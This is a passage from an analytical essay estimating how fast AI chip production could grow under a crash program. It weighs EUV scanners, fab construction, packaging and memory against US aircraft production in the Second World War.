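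Chipmakers now wait as long as eight months for equipment, up from three to six, according to unnamed industry sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. To get its tools on time, TSMC has apparently stopped haggling over prices. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Test equipment is also under strain because Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

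An eight-month wait is short compared with the 17 to 23 months of unfilled orders in 1951 and 1952, and suggests that most toolmakers can still respond within a year. The wait for EUV scanners is longer. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030.

### How many AI chips the scanners could make

The number of scanners sets a ceiling on how many AI chips the world can produce each year:

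chips per year = scanners × exposures per scanner per year ÷ exposures per wafer × working chips per wafer

An exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner. Patel estimates that a scanner handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that makes about 591,000 exposures.

For one gigawatt of data centers with Nvidia's Rubin chips, Patel counts 55,000 leading-edge wafers and about 2 million EUV exposures in total. That is about 36 exposures per leading-edge wafer. The wafer itself needs about 20, and the rest are for wafers used to make memory and other parts.

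Chipmakers rarely publish how many working chips they get from a wafer, so it has to be estimated from power use. About half of a data center's power goes to its chips, so one gigawatt can run about 417,000 of Nvidia's 1,200-watt B200s. Dividing by 55,000 wafers gives 7.6 chips per wafer.

This is probably too low. The largest area a scanner can print at once is 26 by 33 millimeters, and about 60 pieces of silicon that size fit on a wafer. Each B200 uses two, so a wafer without defects would yield about 30 chips. Defects explain some of the gap, as does the use of some of Patel's wafers for other chips in the same servers. But his wafer count may also be too high.

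With these inputs, the 275 scanners in use at the start of 2026 could make

275 × 591,000 ÷ 36.4 × 7.6 ≈ 34 million chips a year

if they made nothing except AI chips and their memory. That is enough for about 81 gigawatts of data centers. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Ceiling (million chips a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34 |
| Scanners in use | 275 | 300 | 37 |
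| Share of time running | 90% | 95% | 36 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 160 | 72 |
| Exposures per leading-edge wafer, with its share of other parts | 36.4 | 41.4 | 30 |
| Working chips per wafer | 7.6 | 15 | 67 |
| Share of scanner time used for AI | 100% | 50% | 17 |

The speed of the scanners is one of the most uncertain inputs. ASML rates the older of its two main models at 160 wafers an hour and the newer one at 220 or more, two to three times Patel's figure. These ratings assume a fixed amount of light per wafer, but difficult layers need more, so production is slower than the rating by an amount that depends on the chipmaker. The true ceiling could easily be twice 34 million.

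Even the lower ceiling of 81 gigawatts was nearly five times the rate of production in the third quarter of 2025. The AI chips sold that quarter had a combined rating of about 2.1 gigawatts, and a year of sales at that rate would fill about 17 gigawatts of data centers. AI chip production could therefore grow for some time by taking scanner capacity from phones and personal computers, much as tank production grew by taking over car factories.

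But if AI chip sales keep doubling each year in watts, they would reach the ceiling toward the end of 2028, even with all the new scanners ASML plans. If other products kept half of the scanner time, AI would use up the other half during 2027. Doubling the ceiling would delay each date by about a year and a half.

### Could scanner output double every year?

ASML has never tried to expand as fast as possible, so its past growth is a poor guide to how fast it physically could. Patel says ASML and its suppliers have lived through several busts and don't believe the largest forecasts of AI demand. Machine tool makers in the Korean War were also cautious until the government guaranteed them orders. A similar guarantee could cover Zeiss and the smaller suppliers, which might otherwise be left with unused plants.

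Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion, while the scanners needed to supply it in a year cost $1.2 billion and last for many years. Even if buyers paid double for the scanners, the total would rise by less than 3%. ASML already plans to produce 1.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, without a government program. Unlike Cincinnati Milling's one-off machines, its scanners are copies of an existing design.

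The wartime toolmakers had advantages that ASML lacks, though. There were hundreds of them, and over a thousand ordinary machine shops could take on part of their work. The American toolmakers of 1939 had also just come through a depression, so they could start with idle capacity. ASML relies on Zeiss for mirrors that no other company can make. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them and doubts that anyone could train new staff quickly. Each major part of the scanner also has its own chain of specialized suppliers, and scanner output can't double unless every chain doubles its output.

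Doubling output would also take time to add much to the number of scanners in use. If ASML somehow made 130 scanners in 2027 and 260 in 2028, 730 would be in use at the end of 2028, only 36% more than under its current plan. If it doubled output again in 2029, the total would reach 1,250 by the end of that year, about 1.8 times as many as with continued 30% growth.

On this evidence, guaranteed orders could probably keep scanner output growing faster than the planned 30% a year, perhaps close to the 1.5-fold growth of 2026. Output seems unlikely to double every year before the Eindhoven site opens, because money can't quickly replace the missing specialists and a government would have nobody else to give the work to.

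### Getting more from the scanners already installed

Adding shifts could increase scanner output by only about 11%, because scanners already run about 90% of the time. There is also no reserve of unused machines in schools or warehouses. About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

Upgrading existing scanners could add more capacity. ASML can fit parts from its newer model to scanners already in fabs, which raises their rated speed by 37%, from 160 wafers an hour to 220. Upgrading 100 of the 275 scanners would add as much capacity as 37 additional machines, more than half of ASML's planned output for 2026. ASML has been doing these upgrades since at least 2025, so chipmakers already have part of the gain. Its next model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour. Faster scanners raise a fab's output only if the deposition, etching and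 inspection machines around them can keep up.

Chipmakers could also make some AI chips on older production lines that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this may happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but he warns that comparing peak speeds makes the older chips look better than they are. AI models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. When each chip does less, more data has to move between chips. For two large models running at the same speed for users, he puts the gap between Nvidia's last two chip generations at about 20-fold, though both use similar manufacturing technology. Much of that gap comes from better networking and design, some of which Nvidia could build into a new chip for the older lines.

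## Building and qualifying a chip factory

A chipmaker with enough machines on order still needs a building for them and a manufacturing process that works there. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (LSEG's transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That makes three to five years to full output, compared with an average of 31 months for a new American aircraft assembly plant in the Second World War. Wei was answering a question about a possible competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the dates of past projects roughly support his estimate.

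### From permits to full volume

An American fab needs state, local and federal approvals before construction can start, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The main obstacle has been the preconstruction permit under the Clean Air Act, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. The law gives agencies up to a year to decide once an application is complete. CSIS warned in 2022 that federal chip subsidies could trigger a further environmental review, but in October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized projects from that review.

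Builders then put up the shell and fit it with power, water, gas lines and a cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Before any production tools arrive, the chipmaker checks that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Many tools take only hours or days to install and tune, but an EUV scanner takes much longer.

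The next step is process transfer, in which engineers reproduce thousands of steps from an existing fab and verify them at the new one, according to the Arizona Technology Council, citing Nikkei Asia. Two machines of the same model never behave exactly alike, so engineers adjust the settings until the new fab's wafers match those from the existing one. During qualification, they make test chips and then customers' chips, and check that the chips work and keep working under heat and electrical stress. Qualifying the lines and ramping them up can take up to a year after the tools are in place, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

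Chipmakers usually install tools in batches and sell chips from the first batch while they install the rest. So a fab may still be far from full output when the company announces "volume production".

### Why corrections are slow

A leading-edge wafer has around 80 patterned layers, and a fab typically takes one to one and a half days per layer, so the wafer spends roughly three to four months in process. TSMC's revenue shows a similar delay. Its newest process, 2-nanometer, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but TSMC reported no revenue from it in the following quarter. The process made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Customers'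 own schedules probably account for part of the delay.

An engineer who changes an early step may wait months to find out whether the finished chip is better, so a year allows only three or four complete rounds of testing. To get results sooner, engineers can measure wafers partway through, run only part of the sequence, or move test wafers to the front of every queue, which might halve the time. But they can't skip the processing itself, and extra shifts don't help because fabs already run day and night.

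The number of rounds matters most for large chips. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Suppose a new line starts with 0.4 defects per square centimeter and each round of correction halves them.

| Rounds completed | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
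|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 67% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the AI figures are too low because designers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip. Still, a line could make phone chips profitably for months before it was much use for making large AI processors.

TSMC avoids the worst of this by developing a process long before it fills a fab with tools. In July 2026, it reported a yield close to 90% on a memory test chip made with its next process, A14, which is scheduled for volume production in 2028. Such chips are easier to make than AI processors, though. A second fab using the same process starts further ahead because engineers have already found most of the faults at the first. TSMC's first Arizona fab has reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City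 of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

### How long fabs have taken

The most complete historical figures come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The roughly 635 fabs it covers, all built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, took an average of 682 days (about 22 months) from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 19 months, while Taiwan averaged 21 and the Americas 24.

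The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan averaged 20 months in the 1990s, 23 in the 2000s and 21 in the 2010s. China cut its average from 25 months in the 2000s to 22 in the 2010s while building more fabs.

These averages are too short to use as a forecast for a leading-edge fab today. They leave out the time to get permits, stop at first production rather than full output, and include many older and simpler fabs. They also exclude expansions at existing sites, which TSMC often prefers.

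The next table gives dates for some larger projects. Where production has not started, the dates are the companies' latest schedules.

| Fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production | Months from construction to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan, first phase (5 nm) | January 2018 | Early 2019 | Second quarter of 2020 | 27–29 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab (older processes) | April 2022 | By early 2024 | End of 2024 | 32 |
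| TSMC Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | Spring 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 43 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Autumn 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | At least 55 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | April 2025 | September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest | About 41, if tools to volume takes a year |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | September 2022 | | 2030 or 2031 | At least 88 |

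TSMC first planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab made its first engineering wafers in April 2024, about 16 months after the first tools arrived, and reached volume production six to eight months later. Most of the delay therefore came from getting the plant ready to run rather than from raising its yield. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* also points to a shortage of American builders with fab experience.

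The second Arizona fab has taken longer, mostly for other reasons. TSMC finished the building in April 2025 but was only installing tools a year and a half later. Fitting out the cleanroom must have taken some of that time, but part of the wait was TSMC's choice. It had planned production for 2028 and moved it forward when American customers pressed for chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

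TSMC may also have become faster at building abroad. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that TSMC has cut overseas construction time from about six quarters to four or five. That can't include all the work done before the tools arrive, because the schedule in Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) has the first tools arriving at the third Arizona fab 29 months after groundbreaking.

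Intel's Ohio project shows how uncertain demand can delay a fab. Intel first aimed to start production there in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match its spending to demand, and that summer it slowed construction again. Aircraft makers hesitated in 1940 for much the same reason, until the government took on most of the financial risk. Guaranteed orders could probably have removed a good part of Intel's delay, so the 88 months should not be taken as the time a fab requires.

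### What a crash program could shorten

| Stage | Fab | Wartime aircraft plant | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals and contracts | Up to a year or more in the United States | 3–4 months for the new bomber plants | Legal authority |
| Construction to first tools | About 12–29 months | 18 months to the first acceptable plane, including tooling | Money, extra shifts, more builders |
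| First tools to volume production | About 9–24 months | Included above | Experienced staff, a process that already works elsewhere |
| Volume production to full output | 12–24 months | 13 months | Faster tool deliveries |

Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. It attributes the gap to slow American permits and to American crews not building around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. If that is right, a determined government could save up to 19 months on an American fab. It could save far less in Taiwan, where companies already build this way and TSMC is putting most of its new fabs.

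Governments could also pay for fab buildings before anyone needs them. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of the capital cost of a fab on a new site, with most of the money going on equipment, so building an empty shell early is a fairly cheap way to save time. If the cleanroom were already built, it would take roughly 20 months to reach volume production: up to eight months, at present, for most types of tools to arrive, and about a year to start production. Scanners could take longer to arrive.

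The final year before volume production is much harder to shorten. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to take 9 to 12 months to go from the first tools to volume production, even though the process is proven, customers are eager and the team has already opened a fab next door. Wei has said this stage usually takes about a year, according to a news report on the forum SemiWiki.

Aircraft plants such as Willow Run also had difficult start-ups, but a mechanic could file down a part that didn't fit, and a plane with a minor fault could go to a modification center. Nobody can repair a wafer that received a bad layer two months earlier. A wartime manager could also put more people on a late job, while engineers at a fab with a low yield mostly need better information, which they get only as fast as the wafers come out.

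### TSMC's expansion plan

According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had almost 25 projects under way worldwide. *台积电法说四大焦点 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) puts the number of fabs at almost 20. Both list 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so the higher figure probably includes projects that are not whole fabs. Several of the plants will package chips rather than make wafers, and they will open over several years.

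TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for its 3-nanometer process because of AI demand. New fabs are due to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona that autumn or slightly before, and in Kumamoto in 2028. In October 2026 it added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, so TSMC had probably already started work on the site or had a building it could use. It is also converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work, which produces more advanced chips but adds few wafers overall.

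The company doesn't say how fast its total output of leading-edge wafers will grow. It does expect 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, its three newest processes brought in 8% (2 nm), 33% (3 nm) and 28% (5 nm) of revenue. Of their combined 69%, the 2-nanometer share was therefore 12%, the 3-nanometer share 48% and the 5-nanometer share 41%. As a rough guess, suppose these are also their shares of wafers, and that 2-nanometer output grows 2.2-fold in 2027, 3-nanometer output grows by a quarter, and 5-nanometer output stays flat:

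0.12 × 2.2 + 0.48 × 1.25 + 0.41 × 1.0 ≈ 1.27

Leading-edge wafer output would then grow by about 27%. The 2-nanometer process was still ramping up, so its share of capacity may be larger. If that share were 25%, total output would grow by about 40%. A range of 20 to 40% seems reasonable, and growth of about 25% a year in the world's stock of EUV scanners fits the lower half of that range.

AI chip output can grow faster than this if manufacturers shift wafers from other products. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow an average of 55 to 60% a year over five years, and by July Wei expected faster growth. Some of that revenue growth will come from higher prices.

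Growth in wafer output may also speed up after 2027. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, about 1.8 times its yearly average over the previous three years. Much of that spending will not add to wafer output until 2028 or later. Analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

It is hard to tell how close this is to the fastest possible expansion. Wei said in April that TSMC was bringing in equipment as early as it could. But he discounts what customers say they will need, and checks on the progress of their data centers so that chips don't end up in storage. In July the company saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, which suggests it could have planned for somewhat more. A buyer who guaranteed to take every wafer would remove TSMC's main reason for caution.

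### Many fabs at once

Starting more fabs at the same time makes capacity grow faster later, but it adds no capacity until the first of them opens. Suppose a chipmaker has 20 fabs of equal capacity and opens four more each year, and each takes three years to build. At the start of year 0, a government pays it to begin building 12 fabs a year instead of four.

| Start of year | Fabs open, normal plan | Annual multiplier | Fabs open, crash program | Annual multiplier |
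|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | | 20 | |
| 1 | 24 | 1.20 | 24 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 28 | 1.17 | 28 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 32 | 1.14 | 40 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.13 | 52 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.11 | 64 | 1.23 |

For more than two years, the crash program looks like a failure because it has cost a great deal and produced no extra chips. Then capacity jumps by 43% in a year. Growth slows again unless the chipmaker starts more fabs every year. In the example, each fab reaches full output on the day it opens, so the real jump would be later and more gradual.

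Fabs that open together can learn from each other, because a fault fixed in one is usually worth fixing in the others. But each fab needs people who have started one up before. TSMC keeps the first fabs for a new process in Taiwan, close to its research staff, and its first Arizona fab was late even though TSMC could send experienced technicians from Taiwan. If it were starting up 12 fabs at once, it could send far fewer to each.

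## How many suppliers and steps stand behind an AI chip

A fab makes only bare pieces of silicon. Turning them into an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, also takes memory, packaging and many materials from other companies. A skeptic of the wartime comparison might argue that too many companies are involved for all of them to expand together.

Three measures describe how deep a supply chain is. The first is the number of tiers of suppliers behind a product. The first tier sells to the product's maker, the second tier sells to the first, and so on. The second measure is how many inputs have only one or two makers. The third is substitution time, which is how long it takes to replace a supplier or a material, including testing that the replacement works.

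### Bombers had long supply chains too

*The Production Record* cites an estimate of more than 162,000 subcontractors in the American aircraft industry. The estimate may count a workshop once for every company it supplied, but the supply chains were certainly long. Consolidated Vultee, which designed the B-24, had up to 100 subcontractors, and some of them passed work on to others. The companies building the B-29 had thousands. Chipmaking also involves thousands of suppliers, and ASML alone has about 5,100, but no count shows that chipmaking involves more suppliers than the bombers did.

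Wartime shortages spread through these tiers much as shortages do now. When small subcontractors couldn't get machine tools, their parts arrived late and delayed production of engines and whole planes. In March 1942 a War Department official told the White House that Ford could double its daily output of one type of aircraft engine if it had enough aluminum.

Wartime officials could usually give the work to another plant, though. Three plants built the B-17, five built the B-24 and four built the B-29. In *Second Source Manufacturing*, Johnstone (2023) used wartime labor records to measure how much the later plants gained from the first plant's experience. "Learning loss", the share of the first plant's labor savings that does not carry over to a new plant, averaged 36% across nine later plants.

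In Johnstone's example, a plant needs 20,000 hours for its first plane and about 4,000 for its 150th. A second plant with a 36% loss would need about 9,750 hours for its first plane. That is more than twice what the first plant needs for its 150th plane, but less than half of what it needed for its first.

The loss was only 3% at Fort Worth, where Consolidated Vultee sent managers and engineers from its original B-24 plant. At Willow Run it was over 100%, so Ford's first planes took more labor per pound than Consolidated's first planes had. Ford had rejected Consolidated's methods and had to redo 30,000 drawings because the originals left many details to skilled workers. Eight of the nine plants eventually caught up with the first plant's learning curve.

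Those nine plants are a favorable sample, because all of them eventually made bombers in large numbers. Most also belonged to experienced aircraft companies. According to Air Force Magazine's *Who Built the Airplanes?* (2009), eleven prewar firms built 77% of all the planes.

Aluminum was the input most like today's chipmaking bottlenecks, because Alcoa was its only American producer in 1940. The Army Air Forces tried to get around an aluminum shortage with steel and wooden planes, but the planes were disappointing, and producing more aluminum solved the problem. Having a single producer didn't prevent fast growth, because Alcoa knew how to build more plants of the same kind.

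### What goes into an accelerator

Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge processors in volume, and TSMC dominates the 3-nanometer process that many AI chips use. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. One of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators uses eight stacks of it.

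In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that carries data between them. The research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

The interposer rests on a substrate, a small circuit board with many layers. Several Asian companies make substrates, but nearly all of them buy the insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that let a scanner print a pattern, come from a small group of mostly Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Two other Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for EUV masks. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that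 the packaging shortage has already spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials.

Replacing one of these inputs can take more than a year even when the substitute is fairly simple. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but Tom's Hardware reports that production will ramp up only in the first half of 2028. Even replacing a liquid such as photoresist can change the yield. If engineers need three rounds of test wafers to check the new one, at three to four months a round, switching takes about a year.

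| | B-24 or B-29 bomber | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of suppliers | Several | Several, with more behind each machine |
| Inputs with one or two makers | Aluminum in 1940, and probably few others | EUV scanners, their mirrors, EUV mask blanks and substrate film; TSMC also does most of the leading-edge work and packaging |
| Time to replace a supplier | About 31 months for a new assembly plant | 15–20 months for interposers, three to five years for a leading-edge fab |

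An accelerator has more inputs that hardly anyone besides their current suppliers could make. This sets the two products apart more than the number of suppliers, which doesn't clearly differ between them. A concentrated industry can still grow quickly if its main company knows how to copy its own plants, as TSMC is doing for packaging.

### How fast packaging is growing

Analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers a month, because TSMC mounts chips on a wafer-sized interposer and then cuts it up. TSMC hasn't confirmed any of the current estimates. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites the China Times for more than 130,000 and 200,000 for those years. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, gives a slower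 schedule.

| Estimate | 2026 | Later capacity | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 | 2.1 |
| Asianet Newsable | 130,000 | 200,000 in 2027 | 1.5 |
| AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 | 260,000 by 2028 | 1.4, if it takes two years |

Some of the spread may come from mixing yearly averages with year-end figures. TSMC itself forecast in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to TrendForce. That would be roughly a 19-fold increase in five years.

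Packaging is growing more slowly than American airframe production did from 1940 to 1944, when output by weight multiplied by an average of 2.6 a year. The current rate falls between the airframe rates for 1943 (2.4) and 1944 (1.5). But TSMC is expanding without any mobilization, and forecasts have tended to be too low. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (December 2024) reported an expected 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which is below every current estimate in the table.

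It's unclear how much faster packaging could grow with unlimited money. Suppliers told DIGITIMES that builders already work around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new plants (*傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢*, 2026). Other packaging companies could do more. DIGITIMES expects demand for similar packaging from ASE and Amkor to reach 5.5 times its 2026 level in 2027, though from a low base.

Reports also disagree about how severe the shortage is. In June, TrendForce (2026) cited investors who expected the gap between packaging supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026).

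The number of chips can also grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers, because fewer accelerators fit on each wafer as they get larger. DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, at about ten accelerators per wafer. Epoch AI's data put sales at 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, or about 11 million a year. Reaching 26 million in 2027 would mean growth of roughly 1.6 times a year, though the two counts may not cover the same chips. If performance per chip also keeps rising 1.6 times a year, compute would grow about 2.5 times a year, the same as now.

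### The memory shortage

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and factories take time to build, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). Samsung said in July that shortages would probably last through 2028. Micron expects supply to be "much tighter" in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*.

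All three companies profit when customers believe this, so their contracts are better evidence than their forecasts. Customers have committed to buy more than 75% of the memory Micron plans to make in fiscal 2027. They have pledged $32 billion under its long-term agreements, some of which run through 2031. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

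These agreements do some of what the government's pool orders did for toolmakers, by assuring memory makers of sales before they expand, but they don't remove all of the risk. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that by July investors were asking whether spending on AI data centers could push the memory market back into oversupply. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to the risk of overcapacity. A government guarantee might therefore speed up expansion, as it might for ASML and TSMC.

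Revenue is a poor guide to how fast memory output is growing. Micron's quarterly revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year, but no memory maker can add factories that quickly, so most of the rise must have come from higher prices. An Asus executive told Business Standard that memory's share of the cost of a device had risen from 10–15% to nearly 50% in two years.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

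American car plants gave the tank program a large reserve of factories in 1942. The nearest equivalent for AI chips today is the capacity used to make phone and PC chips. According to SemiMedia, TrendForce finds that most high-end phone and PC processors still use the same 3-nanometer process as many AI chips.

The size of the gain depends on how much capacity AI already uses. If AI has a share *s* of the wafers and a government diverts a fraction *d* of the rest, AI chip output is multiplied by

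1 + *d* × (1 − *s*) / *s*

TSMC doesn't publish *s*, but the EUV scanner figures allow a rough estimate. If AI chip sales, measured in watts, doubled again in the year to the third quarter of 2026, they were enough to fill about 34 gigawatts of data centers a year. The roughly 315 scanners then in use could have supported about 93 gigawatts a year, or twice that if they ran faster than Patel assumes. AI's share was therefore perhaps 18 to 37%.

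| AI's share of wafers | Gain from diverting half of the rest | Gain from diverting all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3.3× | 5.6× |
| 37% | 1.9× | 2.7× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 2.0× |

Diverting all the other wafers to AI chips isn't realistic, because some of them are used for server processors and networking chips that AI data centers need. Diverting half would multiply AI chip output by 1.9 to 3.3, but only once. If output is doubling every year, that equals 11 to 21 months of normal growth. The extra chips could arrive within months, since the fabs would only be switching designs.

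Memory would probably limit the gain to much less. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so an accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM uses about as much wafer area as the memory in 72 phones with 8 gigabytes each, or in 36 PCs with 16 gigabytes each. The world makes roughly 1.2 billion phones and 250 million PCs a year. Halving production of both would free enough memory wafers for about 12 million accelerators, which would add around 45% to the 26 million that DIGITIMES expects for 2027. The memory makers would also need more equipment for stacking and testing. Taking memory from ordinary servers could increase the gain, while accelerators with more memory would reduce it.

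Packaging would have to grow as well. Most phones and PCs don't use CoWoS, so making fewer of them frees hardly any of it.

High prices are already diverting some capacity without any government order. Global PC shipments fell 21.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Business Standard. Counterpoint Research found that Indian phone shipments fell 20%, and that shipments of phones under 20,000 rupees fell 47%. Cheap phones rarely use leading-edge processors, so making fewer of them frees more memory than 3-nanometer wafers. Part of the current growth in AI compute comes from this diverted capacity, which leaves less for a later crash program to divert.

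### Why the slowest input sets the pace

If every accelerator needs a fixed amount of each input, output is the smallest of the amounts that the inputs allow:

chips = minimum of (chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows)

Suppose packaging is the scarcest input at first but its supply doubles every year, while wafer and memory supply grow 30% a year. The invented numbers below show how many million chips each input could support.

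| Year | Packaging | Wafers | Memory | Chips made | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 1.7× |
| 2 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 80.0 | 35.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 1.3× |

Packaging capacity grows eightfold in three years, but chip output less than triples. Output can grow by 70% in the first year because there are spare wafers and memory. After that, adding packaging capacity doesn't raise output because there isn't enough memory.

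The real industry could follow a similar path. CoWoS capacity may grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 in 2027, but leading-edge wafer output will probably grow by only 20 to 40%, and the stock of EUV scanners by about 25%. Once manufacturers can't divert any more wafers to AI chips, growth in AI chip output has to fall to about the growth rate of wafer or memory supply, unless each chip needs less wafer area or memory.

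Designers can change that requirement. If they cut the memory in each chip by 20% in year 2 of the example, the same memory supply is enough for 27.5 million chips, but output rises 23%, to 27.0 million, because wafers become the limit. If each chip also does 10% less work because it has less memory, total compute rises by only 11%.

Chip companies are already making substitutions of this kind in packaging. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia and AMD to have ASE and Amkor package some of their server processors, which would leave more CoWoS capacity for accelerators. Amazon plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google will adopt a version of EMIB for a new TPU a year later. EMIB connects chips through small pieces of silicon inside the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer.

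New designs can also make a shortage worse. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin may take up to seven times as long to test as its Hopper generation. If so, testing chips at the same rate would take up to seven times as much equipment.

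## Electric power and data centers

AI chips need a building and a steady supply of electricity to run. American factories had a similar problem in the Second World War, when aluminum smelters, chemical plants and shipyards all needed more power at once. The country had to multiply its aircraft production many times over, but it met the demand for electricity without a comparable expansion of its power supply.

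### How wartime factories got their electricity

The table shows American electricity use by year, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. The total includes electricity lost in the wires, so it is close to what power plants produced.

| Year | Total (billion kWh) | Annual multiplier | Primary metals (billion kWh) | Homes (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 181.7 | | 22.8 | 24.1 |
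| 1941 | 210.4 | 1.16 | 29.6 | 26.6 |
| 1942 | 235.5 | 1.12 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| 1943 | 270.2 | 1.15 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| 1944 | 283.7 | 1.05 | 43.2 | 34.6 |
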